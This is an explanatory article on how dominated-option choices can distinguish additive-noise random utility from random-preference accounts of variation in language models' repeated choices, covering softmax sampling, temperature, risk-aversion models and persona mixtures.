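# Choosing dominated options: a test between random utility and random preference in language models

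## Dominated options and why repeated choices vary

A dominated option is worse than another option on the menu in at least one respect and better in none. For example, a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying $90 and otherwise nothing is dominated by one with a 50% chance of paying $100 and otherwise nothing. Economists use dominated options to study why a person who faces the same choice twice may answer differently, and some researchers now present them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

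Suppose a language model faces this choice 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and picks the $90 ticket 3 times. Its other 97 choices suggest that it doesn't prefer the $90 ticket, so the 3 need another explanation. Under the additive-noise account, the model has a fixed value for each ticket, but every choice adds a random error to each value, and these errors occasionally make the $90 ticket's total higher. Under the random-preference account, the model randomly draws a complete ranking of the options each time and follows it without error. If every ranking it might draw puts more money above less, it never picks the $90 ticket, so this account can't explain the 3 choices. They could also be lapses, which are choices made at random regardless of what the options are worth. A model that flipped a coin 6% of the time and otherwise always picked the better ticket would pick the $90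 ticket 3% of the time on average.

The answer matters mostly for choices where neither option dominates. A 70/30 split between two such options may reflect a graded preference, a mixture of simulated characters with different tastes, or noise. Dominated options may help distinguish these explanations, because even characters with very different tastes should prefer $100 to $90.

Researchers have used each interpretation of the 70/30 split. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the share of answers for each outcome to measure how strongly the model prefers it. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a mixture of several rankings often fits such data better than a single noisy ranking. According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences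 in Language Models* (2026), the preferences a model expresses may belong to the persona it adopts and not to the model.

Current models still vary in their repeated choices. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged pairs of answers written in the styles of different personas, four times for each prompt. All four judgments agreed on only 73% to 79% of prompts. Because one answer in a pair does not necessarily dominate the other, either random utility or random preference could explain this variation.

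People's repeated choices also vary, in experiments on perception as well as on economic choice (Strzalecki 2025, *Random Utility*). Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, list five common explanations: noisy maximisation of utility, systematic departures from rationality, the cost of acquiring information, limited attention and deliberate randomisation. They then investigate two more, learning and indifference. Learning can't explain variation across fresh conversations, because the model carries nothing over between them. Indifference is a plausible explanation for many pairs, because a chooser who values two things equally can alternate between them without making a mistake. It can't explain variation between the two tickets, because nobody who wants money is indifferent between $90 and $100 at the same odds.

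### Two kinds of dominance

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, define a lottery as a probability distribution over a finite set of money prizes. Lottery A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over lottery B if, for every sum of money, A gives at least as high a chance of winning that sum or more, and for some sum a higher chance. Economists usually write the condition with the cumulative probability F(x), the chance of winning x or less. In the form that Dohmen and Gerasimou use, A dominates B if

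$$F_A(x) \le F_B(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \quad \text{and} \quad F_A(x) < F_B(x) \ \text{ for some } x.$$

The inequality looks backwards at first. It points this way because a low F means a low chance of ending up with a small sum. The two tickets pass:

| Sum x | $100 ticket: chance of x or less | $90 ticket: chance of x or less |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $90 | 50% | 100% |
| $100 | 100% | 100% |

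The $100 ticket has the lower figure at every sum from $90 to just under $100, and the two tickets' figures are equal everywhere else.

One lottery can also dominate another when both offer the same prizes with different probabilities. In one pair from Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, both lotteries pay 0, 10 or 20 euros. The probabilities are 10%, 60% and 30% in the better lottery and 20%, 50% and 30% in the worse one, which therefore has a 10-percentage-point higher chance of paying nothing and an equally lower chance of paying 10 euros. This is a little harder to see than the dominance of $100 over $90. Another of their lotteries has probabilities of 15%, 50% and 35%. It has the same expected value as the better lottery of the pair, 12 euros, but neither dominates the other because the new lottery has a higher chance of paying nothing and also a higher chance of paying 20 euros.

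Some of the most detailed evidence on language models uses a different relation, *mean-risk dominance*. One investment portfolio has mean-risk dominance over another if its expected return is higher and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average, is lower. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of portfolios described only by these two numbers.

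Mean-risk dominance doesn't imply first-order dominance. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another 7% and 20%. If each has two equally likely outcomes, the first returns −2% or 18% and the second −13% or 27%. The second has a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation, but it offers an even chance of a 27% return. An investor with enough taste for risk could consistently choose it, and Buchanan and Foster say that rationality alone doesn't rule this out. Their finding that the models respect stochastic dominance is about mean-risk menus.

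The link also fails in the other direction, as the two tickets show. The $100 ticket has an expected value of $50 and a standard deviation of $50, while both figures are $45 for the $90 ticket. Because the $100 ticket has a higher expected value but also a wider spread, neither ticket dominates by the mean-risk test, even though the $100 ticket is obviously the better choice.

### How a language model makes a choice

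A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Buchanan and Foster's prompt describes two portfolios labelled A and B, tells the model to reply with one letter, and ends with the words "I choose Option". The next token is then the choice. To produce it, the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

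$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest logit instead of drawing.

Only the gap between the logits of A and B matters for the odds between them:

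$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the choice. A model that picks the $90 ticket 3% of the time at temperature 1 has odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the $100 ticket, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 3.5. With the same gap, the model picks the $90 ticket about once in a thousand samples at temperature 0.5 and 15% of the time at temperature 2. The model itself is the same in all three cases, so a rate of dominated choices means little unless the temperature is also reported. Experimenters can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, lists it among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

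Because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, some probability goes to tokens that are neither A nor B. That share was tiny for most of Buchanan and Foster's models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave such tokens about a quarter of its probability. The formula also gives every token a nonzero probability as long as the logits are finite and the temperature is above zero. The $90 ticket therefore always has some chance of being chosen, though the size of that chance has to be measured. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is equivalent to adding a random error to each logit.

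The *choice probability* of an option is the probability that the chooser takes it from a given menu. If a model answers immediately, a researcher with access to the logits can compute this probability exactly for one wording and one order of the options. If the model reasons in writing first, different samples may reach the label by different arguments, and the choice probability is an average over all the texts the model might have written. The logits at the final step reflect only one of those texts, so the practical way to estimate the probability is to sample many times and count how often the model chooses the option.

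A model can also favor a label regardless of which option it marks. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolio under both labels, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave nearly all the probability to one label. They therefore present each menu in both orders and average the results to correct for position, and Mazeika and colleagues similarly pool the counts from both orders. This removes the bias from the estimate but can make consistent answers look random. A model that always answered "A" would appear to choose each option 50% of the time.

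### The modal choice and the dominated-choice rate

The statement that a model respects dominance can refer to two different findings. The *modal choice* is the option the model gives the highest probability, however small its lead. The *dominated-choice rate* is the share of sampled answers that pick the dominated option. In the example, the modal choice is the $100 ticket and the dominated-choice rate is 3%.

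Buchanan and Foster measure the modal choice. Their monotonicity index is 1 for a pair if the dominating portfolio has the higher probability and 0 if it doesn't, and all twelve models averaged 1.000. A model would get that score whether it took the dominated portfolio once in a million samples or 49% of the time. They acknowledge that their axiom restricts only which option is more likely, not how likely it is.

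A perfect score on this index is almost no help in identifying where variation comes from, since both accounts predict it. Under random preference with rankings that all favour more over less, the dominating option wins every time. Under additive noise, it wins more than half the time, provided the errors follow the same distribution for both options. Echenique and Tserenjigmid use this kind of agreement to study whether people's choices between lotteries obey expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. They recommend a test based only on which option a person chooses more than half the time. The test stays unbiased under several models of randomness, so it can't discriminate between them.

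The rate of dominated choices can help distinguish random utility from random preference, but measuring it takes many more samples. An experiment at temperature zero shows only the top-scoring answer, not the rate at any other temperature. If the true rate for a menu is 3%, four samples will contain no dominated choice 89% of the time. Even 100 samples with no dominated choices are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of nearly 3%, and three dominated choices in 100 are compatible with anything from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Claiming that a model *never* chooses dominated options requires thousands of samples or access to the logits.

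### Two meanings of "random utility"

The literature often uses "random utility" for both of the accounts under test. In the broad sense, common in economics, a random utility model is any probability distribution over rankings. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's definition, the probability of choosing a lottery from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put it first. This definition covers random preference, and *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) uses "random utility" and "random preference" interchangeably.

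In the narrow sense, "random utility" means that each option has a fixed utility plus its own error. Chawla and colleagues use the term this way when they contrast "random utility models" with their mixture of rankings. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to their data also fits this sense. They describe it as giving each outcome a random utility, but the draws for different outcomes are independent, so each amounts to a fixed average plus a separate error. From here on, "random utility" has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

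The accounts differ in whether the errors for different options move together. The additive form alone doesn't distinguish them because, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out, it loses no generality for a finite set of options. Every fixed utility can be set to zero and the whole utility drawn on a given occasion called the "error". Suppose that a chooser's taste for money changes from one occasion to the next but more money is always better. The values of the $90 ticket and the $100 ticket then rise and fall together, and their order never flips. If each ticket has a separate error, their order can flip.

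The broad sense by itself doesn't forbid dominated choices either. Dohmen and Gerasimou's definition allows every strict ranking of the lotteries, including those that put the $90 ticket above the $100 ticket. To predict that dominated options are never chosen, we must also assume that every ranking with any chance of being drawn is a *monotone ordering*, one that always places a dominating option above the option it dominates.

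## The additive-noise account: every option has some chance

The additive-noise account comes from the psychology of perception. In 1860 Gustav Fechner studied how people tell nearly equal sensations apart, and in 1927 L. L. Thurstone treated each comparison as one between two impressions that vary from moment to moment. When someone lifts two weights, the lighter one sometimes feels heavier. Blavatskyy (2011), in *Stronger Utility*, credits John Hey and Chris Orme with popularising this approach in economics in 1994. They applied it to choices between lotteries, with utility in place of heaviness.

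### From a utility gap to a dominated-choice rate

Let V(A) be the fixed utility of option A. At each choice, the chooser acts on a total that includes a fresh random error:

$$U(A) = V(A) + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U(B) = V(B) + \varepsilon_B$$

Suppose A dominates B, and let d = V(A) − V(B) be the gap between their fixed utilities. The chooser picks B whenever ε<sub>B</sub> − ε<sub>A</sub> is larger than d. If the errors can be any size, the chooser has a positive probability of picking B however large the gap is.

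The exact probability depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the chooser picks A with probability F(d), where F is a rising curve that equals one half when the gap is zero. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call choice rules of this form *Fechnerian*. Normally distributed errors give the probit model. The logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s, uses errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of scale s follows a logistic curve, so the dominated-choice rate is

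$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d/s}}$$

The rate depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. The last column below gives the rate under normal errors whose difference has the same standard deviation.

| Gap divided by noise scale (d/s) | Dominated-choice rate, logit | Dominated-choice rate, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.05% |

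The two error distributions give similar rates at small gaps, but at d/s = 6 the rates differ by a factor of five. A very low rate is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gap unless we know the shape of the error distribution.

The account makes strong predictions once the noise scale is fixed. Suppose a chooser values lotteries at their expected value and picks the $90 ticket over the $100 ticket 3% of the time. Each ticket pays only half the time, so their expected values differ by $5, and the logit formula gives a noise scale of about $1.44. With the same noise, the chooser would pick an $80 ticket over the $100 ticket about once in a thousand choices, but a $99 ticket 41% of the time. The 41% figure is implausible for a chooser who has noticed that the tickets differ only in the prize.

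Researchers disagree about what the error stands for. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, describes it as computational, perceptual or evaluative noise in how the chooser judges the gap. He adds that econometricians usually treat it as something the chooser can see and the researcher can't. On that view, a dominated choice isn't a mistake, because the chooser had a reason the researcher didn't record. It's hard to think of such a reason for choosing the $90 ticket, although a language model's bias toward the label "A" would be one.

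### Equal gaps, equal shares

Because only d/s matters, the additive-noise account with a constant noise scale implies that a chooser must pick the worse option equally often in a dominance pair and in a risk-return trade-off with the same utility gap. For example, a risk-neutral chooser values both the $90 ticket and a sure $45 at $5 less than the $100 ticket. If this chooser picks the $90 ticket over the $100 ticket 3% of the time, they should also pick the sure $45 over the $100 ticket only 3% of the time, even though many sensible people would prefer the sure $45.

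This example assumes risk neutrality, but we can test the account without assuming any particular attitude to risk. Suppose a model chooses the $90 ticket over a sure $40 half the time. Under the additive-noise account, the two have the same fixed utility, so the model should choose the $100 ticket over each of them equally often. If it chooses the $100 ticket over the sure $40 only 60% of the time, it should choose the $90 ticket over the $100 ticket 40% of the time. If it did so only 3% of the time, that would contradict constant-scale noise, whatever the shape of F.

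Blavatskyy thinks human data go against the account on this point. People's choices vary a great deal when neither lottery dominates, but people rarely choose a dominated lottery, whereas the constant-scale model produces much the same variability in both situations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid raise a related problem for the version in which V is expected utility. Each lottery gets its own independent error, so the utilities behind any single choice almost never have the expected-utility form, even though the average preference obeys the theory.

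### Why sampling a token fits the logit formula

The best case for the account in language models is the proof by Buchanan and Foster that the softmax rule is equivalent to adding a random error to every logit and taking the highest total:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

As before, u<sub>i</sub> is the logit and τ is the temperature. The logit serves as the fixed utility and the temperature as the noise scale. The errors ε<sub>i</sub> are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution.

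The proof starts from the condition for token i to win. Its total must exceed that of every other token j, which means

$$\varepsilon_j < \frac{u_i - u_j}{\tau} + \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } j \ne i.$$

A standard Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−e<sup>−x</sup>). The errors are independent, so for a fixed value of ε<sub>i</sub>, the probability that every other token j scores below token i is the product of such terms, one for each j.

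The next step is to average this product over the possible values of ε<sub>i</sub>, weighted by the Gumbel density, e<sup>−ε</sup> exp(−e<sup>−ε</sup>). The second factor of the density is exactly the term that the product would have contained for token i itself. Absorbing it gives a sum over the whole vocabulary:

$$K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

Substituting t = e<sup>−ε<sub>i</sub></sup> then turns the average into a simple integral:

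$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K} = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax formula. With two answer labels and negligible probability on other tokens, it reduces to the logit formula above, with the logit gap as d and the temperature as s.

The result holds only if the software samples from the whole vocabulary. Many systems have a setting called *top-p*, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. Buchanan and Foster set it to 1, which removes nothing. If a model gives 97% probability to the $100 ticket and 3% to the $90 ticket, a threshold of 0.95 leaves only the $100 ticket, so the dominated-choice rate drops to zero even though the logits haven't changed.

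The equivalence is weaker evidence about preferences than it may seem. It holds for any finite logits, including those for the next word of a poem, so it can't establish that the logits measure how much the model values the options. Buchanan and Foster supply that link with an assumption:

$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

The number κ converts utility into logits and must be the same for every menu. The term ζ shifts all the logits in a prompt equally, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities. If κ were larger on dominance menus than on trade-off menus, the same utility gap would produce different choice shares on the two kinds of menu, although the softmax proof would still hold.

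The proof also doesn't rule out random preference. A 70/30 split corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.85 at temperature 1. A network might produce that gap because it assigns one option slightly higher utility, or because it has learned that 70% of the people it imitates would choose that option. In the second case, sampling the token would be like picking one of those people at random and taking their choice. The software doesn't have to draw a separate error for each token either, since one random number is enough to select a token with the right probabilities.

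The proof also covers only a single token, so it leaves out variation from any reasoning the model writes before answering.

### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

The main theoretical objection concerns the utilities that economists usually put into the model. In *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA), the utility of x dollars is

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r} - 1}{1-r},$$

or ln x when r = 1. A higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. Consider a choice between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16, which have the same average. Every chooser with r above zero prefers the sure $10, and one would expect the gamble's share to keep falling as r rises. The following table gives the logit predictions with a noise scale of 0.1, along with those for a simple dominance pair.

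| Risk aversion (r) | Picks the gamble over a sure $10 | Picks a sure $10 over a sure $16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 4% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 47% | 49% |

As r rises, the gamble's share falls at first and then climbs back toward one half. It climbs because a higher r flattens the utility curve over these sums, which shrinks all the gaps while the noise stays the same. The problem is even clearer in the last column, where the model predicts that a very risk-averse chooser will take $10 over $16 almost half the time, although the choice involves no risk.

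In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester show that standard random utility models can sharply violate the expected ordering for choices over both time and risk. They argue that this may bias preference estimates and make some preferences impossible to identify. For instance, if the chooser in the table picks the gamble 10% of the time, r could be 1 or a value below 0.5.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that giving each chooser a separate noise scale doesn't solve this with CRRA. In their example, Anne has r = 0.8 and Bob has r = 0.3, and Anne's errors have half the variance of Bob's. Offered a sure $10 or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the safe option 65% of the time and Bob 62%, as expected from her higher r. When all the sums are tripled, the predictions are 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob. The same reversal occurs in their other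 two menus.

The reason is that scaling up the stakes by a factor k multiplies the ratio of Bob's utility gap to Anne's by k<sup>0.5</sup>, where 0.5 is the difference between their risk coefficients. As k grows, this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed ratio of noise scales. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals still occur when the noise scale varies from menu to menu, provided that similar menus have similar noise. The result also holds for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the other widely used utility family.

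These reversals occur between lotteries with equal averages, so they aren't violations of first-order dominance. They matter for predicting the dominated-choice rate from trade-off choices because a researcher must first estimate the utility gap. If the estimate of r is wrong, the predicted gap between $10 and $16 will be wrong too.

### Rescaling the noise or changing the utility

Defenders of random utility mostly blame the distortion on the assumption of a common noise scale. In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) find that it arises only under restrictive assumptions about the noise. If the researcher estimates the noise scale together with risk aversion, the noise estimate absorbs a common change in the size of the utility gaps. In their simulations, when different sets of tasks have different effective scales, letting the noise differ between sets restores stable estimates.

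Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, report something similar in data from human subjects. Using one noise scale for everyone compressed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range, while individual noise scales gave estimates mostly in line with those from other models. This is consistent with Sung and Wincelberg's theorem, because a model can estimate someone's risk aversion well from the choices in one experiment and still make perverse predictions at much higher stakes.

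Keffert and Schweizer also question whether the gamble's share should always fall as risk aversion rises. Suppose two lotteries have the same worst outcome, and one has some extra risk among its best outcomes. An extremely risk-averse person, who looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, will be nearly indifferent between them, so a choice share close to one half is reasonable. Someone moderately risk-averse will care more about the difference. This defence doesn't apply to $10 and $16, whose worst outcomes differ.

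Wilcox's solution, *contextual utility*, divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes on the menu. For a sure $10 against a sure $16, the ratio is 1 at every level of risk aversion, so the dominated-choice rate no longer rises with risk aversion. For the gamble in the table, the ratio in favour of the safe option rises steadily from 0.08 at r = 0.5 to 0.40 at r = 3. However, Sung and Wincelberg report that Apesteguia and Ballester showed the correct ordering can fail again when lotteries involve more than three different prizes.

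Contextual utility also predicts equal choice rates for equal utility gaps when two menus share their best and worst prizes. Prizes range from $0 to $100 both in the choice between the $90 and $100 tickets and in the choice between a sure $45 and the $100 ticket, so a risk-neutral chooser would still pick the $90 ticket as often as the sure $45.

A different solution is to make utility linear in the risk parameter. Buchanan and Foster value a portfolio at

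$$V = \mu - \beta R,$$

where μ is its expected return, R is the average of the squared return, and β measures risk aversion. Raising β always moves the gap in favour of the portfolio with the lower R, so predicted choices change in the right direction. But this utility has a flaw of its own. It amounts to valuing each possible payoff x at x − βx², which starts to fall once x exceeds 1/(2β). If x is in dollars, any β above about 0.0053 ranks the $90 ticket above the $100 ticket, and the dominated option becomes the modal choice. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in their own dominance menus, where the better portfolio always has both a higher μ and a lower R.

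Sung and Wincelberg instead recommend utility families such as the sum of two CRRA or two CARA functions. These don't force reversals under every noise specification, but a more risk-averse chooser can still gamble more often than a less risk-averse one if its judgment is much noisier.

### Error models that exclude dominated choices

All the models so far leave some chance of a dominated choice, but additive errors don't have to. In *Stronger Utility*, Blavatskyy keeps the fixed utility and the random error but limits the size of the error to suit each pair of lotteries. He begins by constructing two reference lotteries. The upper one is the least attractive lottery that is at least as good as both options in the sense of first-order dominance. The lower one is the most attractive lottery that is no better than either option in that sense. If D is the utility difference between these reference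 lotteries, the chooser picks A over B when

$$V(A) - V(B) \ge \epsilon D,$$

where ϵ is a random number between −1 and 1, distributed symmetrically around zero.

If A dominates B, the upper reference lottery is A and the lower one is B. D then equals the utility gap, so the error can never be large enough to reverse the choice. The earlier pairs with equal utility gaps now have very different choice probabilities, as the following table shows for a risk-neutral chooser and an ϵ that is equally likely to take any value in its range.

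| | $100 ticket or $90 ticket | $100 ticket or a sure $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | $5 | $5 |
| Upper reference lottery | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $45 |
| Lower reference lottery | 50% chance of $90, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $45, otherwise $0 |
| D | $5 | $50 |
| Chance of picking the lower-valued option | 0% | 45% |

Blavatskyy compared this model with constant-scale noise on the repeated lottery choices of 53 people. With expected utility as V, his model fitted significantly better for 22 of them and significantly worse for none. He used normally distributed errors here, which have no upper limit and so allow occasional dominated choices. Researchers can still test the two models against each other by varying the gap in dominance pairs. Because D always equals the gap in such a pair, his model predicts the same rate of dominated choices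 whether the alternative to the $100 ticket pays $99 or $10, while constant-scale noise predicts many more with the $99 ticket.

Blavatskyy proposed another such model the same year in *A Model of Probabilistic Choice Satisfying First-Order Stochastic Dominance*. In that model, choice is random only when neither lottery dominates. To fit it to the 53 people, who occasionally chose dominated lotteries, he had to add a chance of lapses. He reported that the model fitted experimental data better than existing ones. In *Comment on "A model of probabilistic choice satisfying first-order stochastic dominance"*, however, Loomes, Rodríguez-Puerta and Pinto-Prades (2014) cite earlier evidence that made them cautious about the paper's claims.

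A dominated-choice rate of zero would therefore count against constant-scale noise if trade-off choices show that the utility gap is small enough to expect mistakes, but it wouldn't refute every model with a fixed utility and random errors. Softmax sampling can't produce a rate of exactly zero, but a language model could come close to Blavatskyy's pattern if its network detected dominance and gave the better option a much higher logit in every such pair. With a logit gap of 10 at temperature 1, it would pick the dominated ticket about once in 22,000 samples, whether that ticket paid $99 or $10.

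## The random-preference account: a dominated option is never chosen

Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, developed the random-preference account as a third approach alongside two then-recent error models. Hey and Orme's model used additive noise, while Harless and Camerer's gave the chooser the same probability of picking the less preferred option in every task.

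Braga states the theory in full in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*. Each person has a set of preference orderings and a probability distribution over that set. Each ordering ranks every pair of options, allowing ties, and is transitive, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. Whenever the person faces a menu, they draw one ordering at random from this distribution and choose the option it ranks highest. If several options tie for first, the person picks among them with equal probability.

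Write p(B ≻ A) for the total probability of the orderings that put B above A, and p(A ~ B) for the orderings that tie them. The chance of choosing B from a menu of A and B is then

$$P(B) = p(B \succ A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(A \sim B).$$

Now suppose that A dominates B and that every ordering the person might draw is monotone. No such ordering puts B above A or ties the two, so both terms vanish:

$$P(B) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = 0.$$

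The dominated-choice rate is exactly zero no matter how the probability is spread over the orderings. This also holds on longer menus, because B can't rank first on a menu that includes A. It holds even if the distribution changes from menu to menu, as long as every ordering in it stays monotone.

The theory does allow a person's most frequent choices to form a cycle. Suppose a person is equally likely to draw the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. They will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though every ranking is coherent. A model that adds noise to a fixed utility for each option can't produce such a cycle if the noise has the same distribution for every option.

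### Drawing a utility function

In the best-known version of the theory, every ordering obeys expected utility. At each choice, the person draws a utility function for money and takes the lottery with the highest expected utility. Braga traces this version to work by Becker and colleagues in 1963, which Loomes and Sugden extended to other theories of preference. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, worked out which patterns of choice this version allows.

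Dohmen and Gerasimou list choosing the dominating lottery among the implications of expected utility theory. To see why, put the possible prizes in order from x<sub>1</sub> up to x<sub>n</sub>. The difference in expected utility between lotteries A and B is

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \big[u(x_{k+1}) - u(x_k)\big]\big[F_B(x_k) - F_A(x_k)\big].$$

The first bracket is positive if utility rises with money. If A dominates B, the second bracket is never negative and is positive in at least one term, so A has the higher expected utility. For the two tickets, the sum is ½[u(100) − u(90)].

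Echenique and Tserenjigmid say that random expected utility always respects first-order dominance. This holds only if every utility function in the set increases with money. They illustrate the model by adding a random error to the utility of each prize. If the errors for $90 and $100 were independent and large enough, some draws would give $90 a higher utility than $100, and the $90 ticket would sometimes be chosen even though every draw obeyed expected utility.

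A set of functions that does meet the condition is

$$u(x) = x^{1-r}, \qquad r < 1,$$

where r again measures risk aversion. Suppose the person draws a new r for each choice. A sure $40 beats the $100 ticket, which pays half the time, when

$$40^{1-r} > \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 100^{1-r}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > 1 - \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.4} \approx 0.24.$$

If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.61, about 60% of draws exceed this cutoff, so the person takes the sure $40 about 60% of the time. Half of 100<sup>1−r</sup> is greater than half of 90<sup>1−r</sup> at every r below 1, so the person always prefers the $100 ticket to the $90 ticket.

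| Choice | First option wins when | Share choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $45 or the $100 ticket | r > 0.13 | 78% |
| Sure $40 or the $100 ticket | r > 0.24 | 60% |
| Sure $40 or the $90 ticket | r > 0.15 | 76% |
| $90 ticket or the $100 ticket | never | 0% |

Additive noise with a constant scale can't reproduce the last three rows together. In the logit version, if a person picks the sure $40 over the $100 ticket 60% of the time and over the $90 ticket 76% of the time, the tickets' utilities differ by about 0.75 noise units. The person would then pick the $90 ticket over the $100 ticket 32% of the time, not 0%.

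The limit on r is needed because, at r = 1 or above, the CRRA formula gives a prize of $0 a utility of minus infinity. Both tickets carry a 50% chance of $0, so both would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and a person who splits ties evenly would take the $90 ticket half the time. A researcher who simulates random preference without limiting r could therefore generate dominated choices by accident.

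Drawing r at random also avoids the reversals that can occur with additive noise. In a choice between a sure sum and a simple gamble, raising every r can only increase the share of draws above the cutoff, so a more risk-averse person never gambles more often.

### Predictions beyond dominance

The random-preference account requires more than a zero dominated-choice rate. *Random Expected Utility* proves that choice probabilities come from a random expected-utility maximiser if and only if they satisfy four conditions. One is a technical continuity condition. Another, which Gul and Pesendorfer call monotonicity, is that adding lotteries to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. This condition is unrelated to monotone orderings.

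Under a condition called extremeness, a person never chooses a lottery that blends others on the menu. For example, add to the sure $40 and the $100 ticket a third option with a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of nothing. Neither of the original options dominates it, but its expected utility is always the average of theirs, so it can never be strictly best. A model that often chose the blend would contradict random expected utility even if it never chose a dominated option.

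The remaining condition, linearity, is a probabilistic form of the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If we cut the probabilities of winning in both options to a fifth, the person faces a 20% chance of $40 or a 10% chance of $100. The cutoff for r is still 0.24, so the 60% share should not change. With constant-scale additive noise, the utility gap falls to a fifth and a 60% share drops to 52%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid use this contrast to show that a common test of expected utility, which checks whether the share stays the same, is fair under random expected utility but biased under additive noise.

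### Characters as preference orderings

The *persona mixture* hypothesis is that a language model's answers vary because they come from different simulated characters, each with a settled preference ordering. If one conversation brings out a cautious character and the next a gambler, and each follows its own ordering without error, the model is a random-preference chooser. As long as every character prefers more money to less, the model should never pick the $90 ticket.

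The idea that a model's output mixes characters is several years old. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a dialogue agent keeps a set of possible roles "in superposition" and never commits to one. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) similarly treats a model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) connect the idea to training in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model first learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, which requires it to simulate them. Later training raises the weight of the characters who would give the answers the developer rewards and lowers the weight of the others. In their formal statement, the result is still a distribution over versions of the assistant, and both chance and the content of the conversation affect which version appears.

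*R²A* (2026) turns this into a formula. For a finite cast of characters, and leaving out any explicit persona instruction, it reads

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\,P(\text{answer} \mid x, z),$$

where x is the prompt, q(z | x) is the probability that the prompt brings out character z, and the last factor is the probability that this character gives the answer. Pure random preference is the special case in which each character's probability of choosing an option is either 0 or 1, apart from ties. Anything in between is within-persona randomness.

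There is better evidence that models simulate characters than that repeated answers come from different characters. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers amplified internal features linked to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing, and the assistant began to show the same trait. This suggests that character traits can drive a model's answers. It doesn't show that giving a model the same prompt 100 times brings out noticeably different characters, and training the model to be one particular assistant should narrow the range of characters.

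Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to make repeated choices between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They first tested a consequence of additive noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly all the models violated this rule by more than sampling error would allow. Holding the wording and the order of the options constant didn't remove the violations.

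They then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For jokes, the number was about three for the same Gemma model, so it can vary by subject within one model.

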